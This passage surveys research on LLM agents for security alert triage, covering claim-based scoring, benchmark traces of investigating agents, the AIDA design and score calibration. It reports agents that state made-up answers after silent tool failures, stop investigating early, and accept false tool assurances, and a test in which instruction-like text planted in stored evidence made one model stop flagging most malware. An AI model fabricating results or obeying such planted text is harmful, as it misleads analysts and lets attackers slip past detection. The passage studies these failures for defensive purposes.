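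The classifier had the advantage of training on files from the same collection. Malware made up 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs but only 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. This pattern lets an LLM score well on these files without understanding what the programs do, but an SOC could not rely on it.

Direct scoring still did better than scoring from listed claims when *MARS* removed this shortcut. Within groups of files built for the same type of processor, direct scoring had the higher balanced accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons. It was also more accurate with every model on the 300 files the simple classifier was least certain about, by a median of 11.2 points. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems more reliable than any of the individual accuracies.

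### Why listing claims may cost accuracy

A badly chosen threshold does not explain the gap. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, claim-based scoring remained 2.2 to 16.1 points behind in balanced accuracy. The weights don't seem to explain it either. In each of 200 trials, *MARS* changed all the weights at random by up to 50% and refitted the threshold. The average result stayed within 2.5 points of the original for every model.

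Work on LLM graders also suggests that the content of the list matters more than how a program combines the items. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the grading criteria and the judgement on each criterion fixed, and varied only how the judgements were combined. More elaborate weighting brought no consistent improvement, and the gain with one grader was only 0.27 percentage points.

But these tests varied only the weights in a sum. A persistence claim might need to count for much more when the same program also hides its code, and no choice of weights in *MARS* can represent that. A model that reads all the evidence and gives a verdict can take such combinations into account.

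The list also discards information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts chosen in advance and then base their answer only on those. These models often lose accuracy because the concepts leave out something relevant. Some newer designs add a second channel for whatever the concepts miss, which can improve accuracy, but the concepts then no longer account for the whole answer.

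*MARS* gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when evidence is reduced to claims. It tested how often a simple text classifier could identify a file's malware family (a group of related malicious programs) from each. The classifier was right for 61.1% of Windows malware and 83.1% of Linux malware when it used the original evidence. When it used the claims, it was right for 44.2% to 57.9% of Windows malware and 72.3% to 81.9% of Linux malware, depending on the LLM. It was about as accurate with the short justifications that LLMs give with direct verdicts as it was with the claims.

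A list of claims is therefore not clearly more informative than a paragraph. The classifier in this test could use the wording of each claim, but the formula uses only the claim's category and severity, so the score is based on less information than the classifier had.

Experiments outside security show that it matters what the model breaks into claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked LLMs whether a reference text fully supported an answer. Incomplete answers counted as only partly supported. On a set of questions whose correct answers had several parts, models that listed the answer's claims and checked each one were 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than models that judged the answer as a whole. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking them one by one does not reveal what is missing.

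The models were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate when they listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer than when they judged the answer as a whole. This is partly because Zhang made the incomplete answers by leaving out half of the reference. On another set, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as judging the whole answer.

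For the constructed sign-in alert, a list made from the logs would contain the new country, the forwarding rule and the trip. A list made from what an investigator needs to know about a forwarding rule would begin with where the rule sends mail, which would show that the address is missing.

Because *MARS* calculates the score as a sum, anything the model doesn't list adds nothing, just as if it were harmless. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) warns of the same error in medicine, where LLMs calculate a patient's risk from clinical notes. If the program treats an unmentioned symptom as absent, it can put the patient in a lower-risk category. The paper recommends checking whether the known facts already settle the category, and asking only for missing facts that could change it. In the sign-in alert, the forwarding address would be one such fact.

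### Repeated runs and altered evidence

A formula always gives the same score for the same claims, but a model may list different claims each time it reads a file. *MARS* ran both methods ten times on 59 files with three of the models. Direct scoring made the same decision about whether to raise an alert in all ten runs for 157 of the 177 file-model pairs, compared with 137 for claim-based scoring.

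On these 59 files, direct scoring was also more accurate in every run with every model, by at least 8.5 points. The size of its lead is less certain, because with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the median lead was 17.8 points on these files but only 3.7 on the full collection.

A further experiment altered the stored evidence for 182 files. Deleting the fields that the system's fixed rules rely on, such as known indicators of malware, lowered the share of malware flagged by 29.2 percentage points with claim-based scoring and by 10.0 with direct scoring. Perhaps the model had fewer claims to list, so the totals fell below the threshold, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the list and the formula.

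Adding harmless-looking material lowered the share flagged by 4.4 percentage points with direct scoring and had no clear effect with claim-based scoring. Text that looked like instructions to the model had no clear effect on average with either method, but it made claim-based scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash stop flagging 28 of the 44 malware files it had flagged before. With GLM-5.2, claim-based scoring still flagged all 64. The tests changed only the stored evidence, whereas a real attacker would have to make these changes without breaking the program.

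### What the stored claims are good for

Stored claims let an SOC recompute and revise its verdicts. *MARS* recomputed 9,456 old verdicts from their claims and got the same label every time, including for 2,366 verdicts from two models that their provider had withdrawn. An SOC can also store direct verdicts, but they have no calculation to repeat.

An SOC can also test a different formula on old cases without new model calls. The system's normal formula uses the model's confidence in each claim and adds points from fixed rules, but the main experiment left out both. The two formulas agreed on only 49.5% of the labels for the same records. The choice of formula can therefore matter a lot, even though moderate changes to the weights had little effect on accuracy. The SOC would still need cases with known answers to decide which formula is better.

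With five of the six models, scoring from listed claims cost an estimated 20% to 41% more than direct verdicts and took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long. The extra cost and time may be worthwhile for an SOC that has to show later how it reached a verdict, or wants to control the rules itself.

An analyst can inspect the calculation, but the claims behind it may still be false. In the constructed example, the analyst can see that persistence added 2.50 points, but the service might be an ordinary updater, or the model might have misread the evidence. *MARS* has an optional second step in which the model marks each claim as supported, a hypothesis or unsupported. The formula in the experiments does not use these marks, so an unsupported claim counts in full. No expert checked the claims, and the study did not measure whether the claims help analysts.

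A model that gives its verdict directly and also lists claims for the analyst could keep the higher accuracy of direct scoring. But the claims would no longer produce the verdict, so the analyst would not know whether they match the model's real reasons. An SOC could instead run both methods and send a file to an analyst whenever the verdicts differ, though *MARS* does not test this.

### An established formula with the wrong inputs

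The weights in *MARS* are one researcher's choice. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is more established, with a public formula and written definitions for all its inputs. It rates how serious a software flaw is. An assessor fills in eight fields, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system, and the formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight LLMs 240 reports of software flaws for which the vendor and the person who found the flaw had agreed on the fields. GPT-4o gave the right severity level, such as medium or high, for 48.8% of the reports when asked for a score outright and 49.6% when it worked through the fields first. Working through the fields first raised a large Llama model's accuracy by about two percentage points and lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 2.5. Always answering "medium" would have been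 right for 39.2% of the reports.

The models still wrote the final score themselves, and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. Two of them filled in fields that give a score of 10.0 and then answered 9.8. A program that applies the formula to the model's fields would prevent these errors, but it wouldn't correct fields the model misjudged.

Misjudged fields were the larger problem, and they mostly made the flaws look worse than they were. Every combination of model and prompting method scored at least 45% of the reports too high. Feng and colleagues found that models treated damage a flaw could lead to as if the report had demonstrated it, and assumed the worst case when information was missing. They also argue that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score requires ruling such routes out.

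Most of the models in this study are old, but a newer one made the same mistake. One report showed that somebody could change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. The newer model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

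Missing evidence can push a score in either direction. It adds nothing to a sum of claims, so it counts as harmless, while a model filling in fields may enter the worst case. For the sign-in alert, the sum would ignore the unknown forwarding address, but a model that enters the worst case would treat it as an address outside the company.

### Testing the items before using them

Another option is to check the listed items before any count towards a score. In *Trident* (2026), an LLM reads records of how known malware behaved in a sandbox and writes detection rules for behaviour that distinguishes the malware from harmless software. The researchers then checked the rules against 7,006 harmless samples, which left 8,648 usable rules. They grouped rules that detect the same behaviour and used the number of groups that match a new file as the measure of confidence.

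An analyst can read the rules that a file matches much as she would read a list of claims. But each rule has already passed a test for false alarms, and the rules don't change between files, so two files with the same recorded behaviour get the same result. The drawback is that new behaviour doesn't affect the score until somebody adds a rule for it.

### Risk indicators for user activity

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a two-stage method for activity logs, in which one model rates a list of risk indicators and a second model classifies from the ratings. The paper reports that this method does far better than asking a model for a verdict on the logs, which seems at first to contradict *MARS*.

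The method divides each user's activity into overlapping windows of ten events, or five for network records. For each window, the first model rates a fixed list of indicators from 0 to 1. Seventeen indicators, such as after-hours activity and USB drive use, are for detecting employees who misuse their access, and 20 are for detecting network intruders. The second model receives only these ratings, for up to 20 windows in order, and labels each window benign or malicious.

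The researchers used two simulated datasets. CERT r5.2 covers 18 months at a company with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom act maliciously. PicoDomain covers a three-day intrusion into a small network. To save computing time, they tested only windows in and around the malicious activity, so 46% of the CERT windows and 36% of the PicoDomain windows were malicious.

The best versions reached F1 scores of 64.1% on CERT and 50.9% on PicoDomain. The same models reached at most 31.0% and 10.6% when they classified the logs directly without examples. However, the models in the direct test read individual log records that were not grouped by user or into windows. The advantage may have come from better-organised input or the different share of malicious items, rather than from the indicators.

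Most versions also failed to beat the F1 score of a program that calls every window malicious. Such a program would score about 63.1% on CERT, where only two of the eight versions beat it, and 53.5% on PicoDomain, where none did.

Alghamdi and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they are perfect. It was 0.146 for the best version on CERT, a weak but real association, and 0.004 on PicoDomain, which is no better than chance. They acknowledge this and do not claim reliable detection on PicoDomain.

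Their main comparison is with GABM, an earlier system of several LLM agents, which had F1 scores of 52.7% and 19.4%. The gains of 11.4 and 31.5 points over GABM are hard to interpret because GABM was tested on classifying individual activities rather than windows, and only about 1.6% of its PicoDomain cases were malicious. The researchers say a like-for-like comparison is impossible.

The indicators carried some information on CERT, where the average rating for USB risk was 0.295 in malicious windows and 0.085 in benign ones. On PicoDomain, no indicator's average differed by more than 0.03 between malicious and benign windows, and the indicators with the largest differences had higher ratings in benign windows. Organising the evidence into a list can't make up for ratings that barely differ between the two.

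On CERT, the F1 score was 58.4% when the first model received each event as a record with named fields, and 52.9% when it received plain log text. With plain text, 45.8% of the flagged windows were malicious, about the same share as picking windows at random would give.

In some versions, the first model also saw the most similar earlier windows from the same user. On PicoDomain, this raised the F1 score of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 13.4 points, though the score was still lower than if everything had been called malicious. On CERT, when the larger model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, did both stages, adding the earlier windows slightly lowered the F1 score but raised the share of benign windows correctly cleared from 13.0% to 33.2%. An SOC might well prefer this version despite its lower F1 score, since the version without earlier windows flagged almost everything.

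The final step is also harder to inspect than the sum in *MARS*. An analyst can read the 17 ratings, but a second LLM weighs them without recording how much each one counted. One of the ratings is an overall risk score for the window, and the second model's instructions for CERT describe a run of values above 0.5 as a confirmed threat. The first model's direct score can therefore decide the verdict, even though the other 16 ratings are also listed.

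## Benchmark traces: how agents use missing, empty and tool-supplied evidence

In the tests of *MARS*, a collector gathered all the evidence before the model read any of it. An agent in an SOC has to decide what to look up and when to stop, so it can judge everything it reads correctly and still reach a wrong verdict. Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to study these choices. Its trace of each investigation records every query, every result and the final decision.

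### Five methods on the same alerts

The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs, which include a staged attack, through a working SIEM. Its detection rules raised alerts as they would have at the time. The benchmark uses 1,247 of these alerts, 225 of which match a step of the attack. The agent starts with one alert, searches the SIEM with a few fixed operations, and must then escalate or dismiss the alert.

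Five methods ran on every alert, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in one pass. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, so each result can guide the next query. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and then revises the verdict.

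Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, had the best F1 score (0.744) but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. CoVe used more than six times as many tokens and dismissed 70.2% of them.

The methods often missed different alerts. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five methods, and only 32 were caught by all five. So for most of the missed alerts, at least one other method escalated the alert using the same search tools.

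### Searches that return nothing

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Self-Refine dismissed 96.2% and 37.6% in the same two cases, and Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%. For benign alerts, the dismissal rates in the two cases differed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

The empty searches may not have caused all these dismissals, because an attack alert with few related records may also be harder to judge. Tsegai and colleagues observed the searches but did not hide records from an agent that would have found them. Direct-Prompt escalated 85 of the 120 attack alerts for which both agents found records, and ReAct escalated 79. This similarity suggests that the searches did matter, and ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records much more often.

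Searching for longer didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its queries came back empty, but only 11.9% when two did. *MARS* found a related weakness in file analysis, where both scoring methods flagged less malware when the evidence lacked known indicators.

Experiments outside security show that agents often accept a poor result that looks normal. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tool calls in 30 tasks with files, databases and web services. When a tool denied access to a file, the four agents tested admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one of these, an agent reported a company's total revenue as $32,000, the sum of half the rows,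 when the true total was $48,750.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also separates failures that come with an error message from those that look like success. This distinction accounts for almost all the variation in its results.

A search that returns nothing usually looks like a success, even if the query was wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services that agents use as tools, describes one that accepts "fellowship" as a type of job but returns zero results and a success code for "internship". A SIEM search for "j.smith" would come back empty in the same way if the mail logs record that user as "smithj".

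### What "no suspicious activity was found" is worth

The traces make it possible to estimate how much an analyst should learn from a dismissal after empty searches. Let *E* be an investigation that finds no records and ends in a dismissal. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{benign}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{benign})}$$

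Across the five methods, *E* happened in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of benign alerts (18.3%). The last fraction is therefore about 1.02, so *E* hardly changes the odds of an attack. Attack alerts made up 18.4% of the alerts dismissed this way and 18.0% of all alerts in the sample.

In an SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a true attack, almost every such dismissal would be correct, but so would almost every dismissal made without any investigation.

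Suppose that the agent in the sign-in case searches the mail logs for messages forwarded by the new rule, gets no records, and writes:

> No suspicious activity was found.

This explanation is grounded, and if the empty search lowered the score, it is also faithful. But the rule may not have forwarded anything yet, or the company may not log forwarded mail. A more useful explanation would be:

> A search for mail forwarded from this account between 02:49 and 04:00 returned no records. The same search for the whole company over the past week also returned none, so these logs may not cover forwarded mail.

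The second search checks whether there were logs for the first to search. Without it, the analyst can't tell whether no mail was forwarded or the logs were missing.

### Reviewing a verdict without new evidence

Self-Refine's self-review step changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe's review step corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. The reviews lowered Self-Refine's F1 score from 0.665 to 0.550 and CoVe's from 0.669 to 0.371.

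Self-Refine mostly shifted verdicts toward escalation, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe changed 79 escalations to dismissals and 78 dismissals to escalations, so its review didn't simply make verdicts more lenient. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had. If an explanation mentions that the agent double-checked its verdict, the analyst should therefore ask whether the check brought in any new evidence.

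Using a different model as the reviewer is not enough either. Kaynar and colleagues first had a stronger model decide whether an agent's final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. They then wrote code to compare the values in an answer with the tools' actual output, and kept the stronger model mainly to monitor the agent's steps. This version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Code can catch a number that appears in no tool result, but it is hard to write code that checks whether an agent searched in the right place.

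### Less evidence before dismissal

A dismissed alert may get no further review, so agents should ideally search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. Each of the five methods made about as many tool calls before dismissing as before escalating, but for four of them, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. This difference partly reflects the earlier finding that empty searches tend to lead to dismissals.

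Newer models also stop too early in other kinds of work. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunds, document handling and healthcare administration. In 175 cases, the agent was supposed to investigate and then take no action. With their makers' own agent software, Claude Opus 5 stopped before completing the required investigation in 34.9% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29.7%. When the same two agents had to investigate and then take one action, they acted too early in 38.8% and 45.8% of the runs in which they tried to act. None of these tasks was alert triage, but the results make it less likely that the problem is limited to GPT-4.1.

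### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to these traces. Its components share a ledger, a record to which they can add entries but whose old entries they cannot change. An investigation proceeds as follows:

1. The Strategist, an LLM, decides what to look up. The Executor runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with the evidence for it.
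3. The Adversary, a separate LLM call, sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the thesis and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge, another LLM call, decides the case or asks for a further round of searches, up to three rounds in total. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may dismiss only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause, or if the investigation has been complete enough to close the alert.

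In one case, a mail account had seven successful logins from the same internal address within three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack because the logins looked scripted. The Adversary argued that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. Its decision also relied partly on the absence of failed logins and outside addresses, but the search had returned the account's other logins, so it had at least covered the right account.

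AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958 on the 1,247 alerts and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five methods. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so 18.4% is close to the minimum for a system that catches every attack.

It also searched more before dismissing an alert, averaging 4.79 tool calls compared with 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert cost about $0.11 and took 12.7 seconds. An SOC with 24,000 alerts a day would spend about $2,600 daily.

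### Where the improvement came from

The challenge and the Judge seem to have had little to do with the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing an alert the Strategist had proposed escalating, which reduced false alarms from 43 to 12. It never changed the dismissal of an attack alert to an escalation, and with GPT-4.1 no case went to a second round. The Strategist must therefore already have proposed escalating all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught.

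Tsegai and colleagues also tested the system on 300 of the alerts with parts of it removed, and the results show much the same thing. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
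| Full AIDA | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system used more than five times as many tokens as the Strategist alone but caught no more attack alerts. Its F1 score was clearly higher than that of the version without a Judge, but its leads over the other two versions were within the margin of error. An SOC that mainly worries about missed attacks might reasonably choose the Strategist alone.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. The model is told that a wrong dismissal is far worse than a needless escalation, and that it should try other search terms when a search finds little. It is also told that a lack of other records doesn't make an alert benign, because a scan may leave no trace beyond the alert. But the Strategist also works with the Executor's tidier records, which may help too, and none of the tests separates the two effects.

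Warning agents about missing evidence may not be enough. Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record in 43 cases, and agents built on three models still acted in about half of the runs. Adding a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three models. AIDA's instructions go further by also telling the model what to do after an empty search.

### How far the results carry

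The 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are very similar to one another. Of these, 126 came from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. In the sample, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 attack alerts and no benign ones.

A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed all others would miss five attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 0.989, higher than AIDA's. Comparing it with AIDA is unfair because nobody could have chosen the two rules without knowing the answers. Still, its score shows that the sample hardly tests whether an agent can tell a scanner's failed web requests from a visitor's.

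AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from other phases: all three about a scan for network services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but an SOC would probably care more about an attacker gaining administrator rights than about another failed web request.

The share of attack alerts missed also differs from the share of attacks missed, because one attack can produce many alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from the directory search, and an analyst might need only one of them to discover it. Alerts from the same attack are also not independent tests, so the comparisons between methods are less certain than they would be with 225 independent alerts.

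Tsegai and colleagues based AIDA's design on mistakes the other methods made with these same 1,247 alerts. They also tuned its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA therefore had an advantage over the five general methods.

A second scenario from the same family of datasets is a better test. It includes password cracking, remote command execution and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 were attack alerts. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and there are no results for the other five methods on this scenario.

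The one missed alert came from another directory search. The Strategist searched for the exact web address in the alert, which appeared only once, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge read the same incomplete evidence and accepted it as enough. Separate reviewers are of limited help in such cases.

Results also depend heavily on the model. On the 300-alert test, AIDA with the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952, but it scored only 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

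### Verdicts with and without an investigation

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) tested what an investigation adds to a verdict. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs from a web server under attack, and with half an hour from a quiet period.

In the workflow, one LLM call reads a summary of network alerts and chooses up to four prepared searches. It can also write its own database query, and it searches the text logs for keywords. A second call summarises the results, and a third returns either a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or a request for one more round. For comparison, the third call also gave a verdict based only on the alert and the first summary. Each of four models ran 100 times in each condition.

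| Model | Attack called malicious, without workflow | Attack called malicious, with workflow | Quiet period called benign, without workflow | Quiet period called benign, with workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

The paper's figures show that, without the workflow, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" about the attack in all 100 runs, Claude 3 Haiku in 99 and Qwen3 in 65. That is a sensible answer to an alert with almost no information. Only Gemma always answered "benign", and it did so for the quiet period as well. These figures contradict the paper's text, which says that all the models wrongly called the attack benign.

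The results show that models judge better with relevant logs than without them. The version without the workflow had no access to those logs, so the results don't show that the workflow is better than another way of organising the work. A closer comparison would put the same log lines into a single prompt.

The attack was also easy to recognise, because the logs contained 286 failed logins to one account and the instructions listed repeated login failures as a sign to look for. Running a model 100 times on one attack measures how consistent it is, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a different attack.

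GPT-5-mini never labeled the quiet period benign. It requested another round in 98 of 100 runs and still ended with "uncertain" every time. The agents in ALERT-BENCH, which had no such option, tended to dismiss alerts when they found nothing. Answering "uncertain" is safer, but an analyst would have to look at every harmless alert.

### When a tool says that all is well

<br>

Agents also rely on judgements from other tools, such as a reputation service's finding that an address is clean. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such findings when they are false. They used program code, which allows a controlled comparison, rather than security alerts.

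The study used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the fix. An analysis program wrote notes about each function. The researchers then falsified some notes, either by reporting a missing safety check as present in the vulnerable version (a false assurance) or by reporting a check as missing from the fixed version (a false alarm). A model can disprove either claim by reading the function. The study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

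False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check reported as missing and found it. In its answers, the model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms, but may have disputed as few as 28% of the false assurances.

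Some models call almost everything vulnerable, so a false alarm can't push them much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \big[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{true notes})\big]$$

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second fixed ones. A positive *A* means that false assurances were more persuasive than false alarms. The researchers specified this test in advance for seven more models, for which *A* averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations.

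When asked to check for errors in a separate call, the DeepSeek model rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Its main failing in the audits therefore seems to have been that it didn't check. But proving that something is absent can also be harder than finding something that is there, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

In the sign-in case, the approved trip works as an assurance. If the travel office entered the trip under the wrong name, an agent that behaves like these models might accept the record and stop investigating. An alarm can also mislead an agent, as when the agent in the university SOC attached a malware report to an unrelated machine. Attackers can also write text into logs that the agent reads.

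Asking the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in a first test, but by only 7 points on new functions, which was not significant. It worked better to check each note in a separate call and then show the auditing model which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection from 54% to 66% when it was given false assurances, without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

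An SOC could also check assurances separately, for example by asking whether the sign-in address fits the employee's hotel or airline. In this study, the code was always available to check against, but for an alert the SOC would have to run another search, which may also return nothing.

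## Measurements of the score: calibration and resolution

Suppose the analyst's screen shows the 0.85 from the sign-in alert as "85". To act on it, she needs to know what the number measures and how often alerts with that score turn out to be attacks.

### What a score of 85 could mean

Like other risk scores, an LLM agent's score could be the probability or the severity of an attack. It could also be the model's confidence in its own verdict, in which case a high score could mean the model is confident that the activity is benign.

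Mixing these up can reverse the order of a queue. Suppose an agent labels one alert benign with a confidence of 95 and another malicious with a confidence of 55. An analyst who takes both numbers for probabilities of attack will open the benign one first. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, give a conversion for questions with two possible answers. For an alert with stated confidence *c*, it is

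$$P(\text{attack}) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the verdict is malicious} \\ 1-c & \text{if the verdict is benign} \end{cases}$$

The two alerts then get 0.05 and 0.55, and the malicious one comes first.

The conversion only works when an agent has two possible verdicts. The agent that Eilertsen and colleagues tested can also answer "uncertain". When it does, there is no obvious way to convert its confidence field, which they describe as "decision strength", into a probability of attack.

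Severity needs a separate score from probability. A 5% chance that someone is copying the customer database may deserve attention before a 90% chance of adware on a spare laptop. An analyst who reads a severity of 85 as a probability will think the theft is 85% likely, and after a few false alarms she may ignore the score.

A "risk" score can partly reflect the chance that the detector itself is wrong. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) describes a detector for internet-connected devices that reports both a confidence score and a risk score. The risk score depends partly on inconsistency and on sensitivity to manipulated inputs. It averaged 0.69 when the detector was wrong and 0.55 when it was right.

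*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses two separate scores in a simulated company network. Conventional software computes a risk from accumulated signals, and an LLM gives its confidence in its own verdict. A small Gemini model closed 31 of 59 attack alerts when a confidence of 0.7 in a benign verdict was enough to close an alert. It closed 17 when a fixed policy raised the confidence threshold to 0.9 and also required a risk below 0.9, but there were 4.6 more false alarms a day. The test does not separate the effects of these two changes.

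### Calibration, ranking and resolution

A probability score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts alerts into bands by score and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{a}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of alerts in band *b*, *N* is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average stated probability and $\bar{a}_b$ is the share of alerts that were attacks. (If the score is a confidence in the verdict, the share of correct verdicts replaces the share of attacks.) In this constructed example, an agent has scored 1,000 alerts:

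| Stated probability | Alerts | Attacks | Observed share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **84** | | | **0.126** |

The scores are 12.6 percentage points off on average, but 45 points off in the highest band, where an analyst is most likely to rely on them. In a security operations center (SOC) where nearly all alerts are benign and get low scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) could be very low even if the high scores were badly wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds that the ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bands.

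The AUC measures how well the scores rank alerts, which is separate from calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. In the example it is 0.82, and halving every score would not change it. A program that gave every alert a score of 0.084, the overall share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its scores would not help analysts decide which alerts to read.

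The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The agent in the table scores 0.102, worse than the 0.077 of the program that gives every alert the same number. If the SOC replaced the agent's three scores with the observed shares of attacks (0.02, 0.15 and 0.40), the Brier score would fall to 0.063. The AUC would still be 0.82, because the alerts would stay in the same order.

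Resolution is the number of distinct, well-spread thresholds that a score offers. The agent in the table uses only three values, so an SOC can escalate 100, 300 or all 1,000 alerts.

Calibration matters most when a team sets its threshold by cost. If a missed attack costs $C_m$ and a needless investigation costs $C_f$, escalating an alert is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{attack}) > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

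If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The agent's stated probability of 0.05 is just above this threshold, but the observed rate of 0.02 is well below it, so the team would investigate 700 alerts that were not worth the cost. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes a similar argument about conventional detectors, whose scores it describes as usually miscalibrated.

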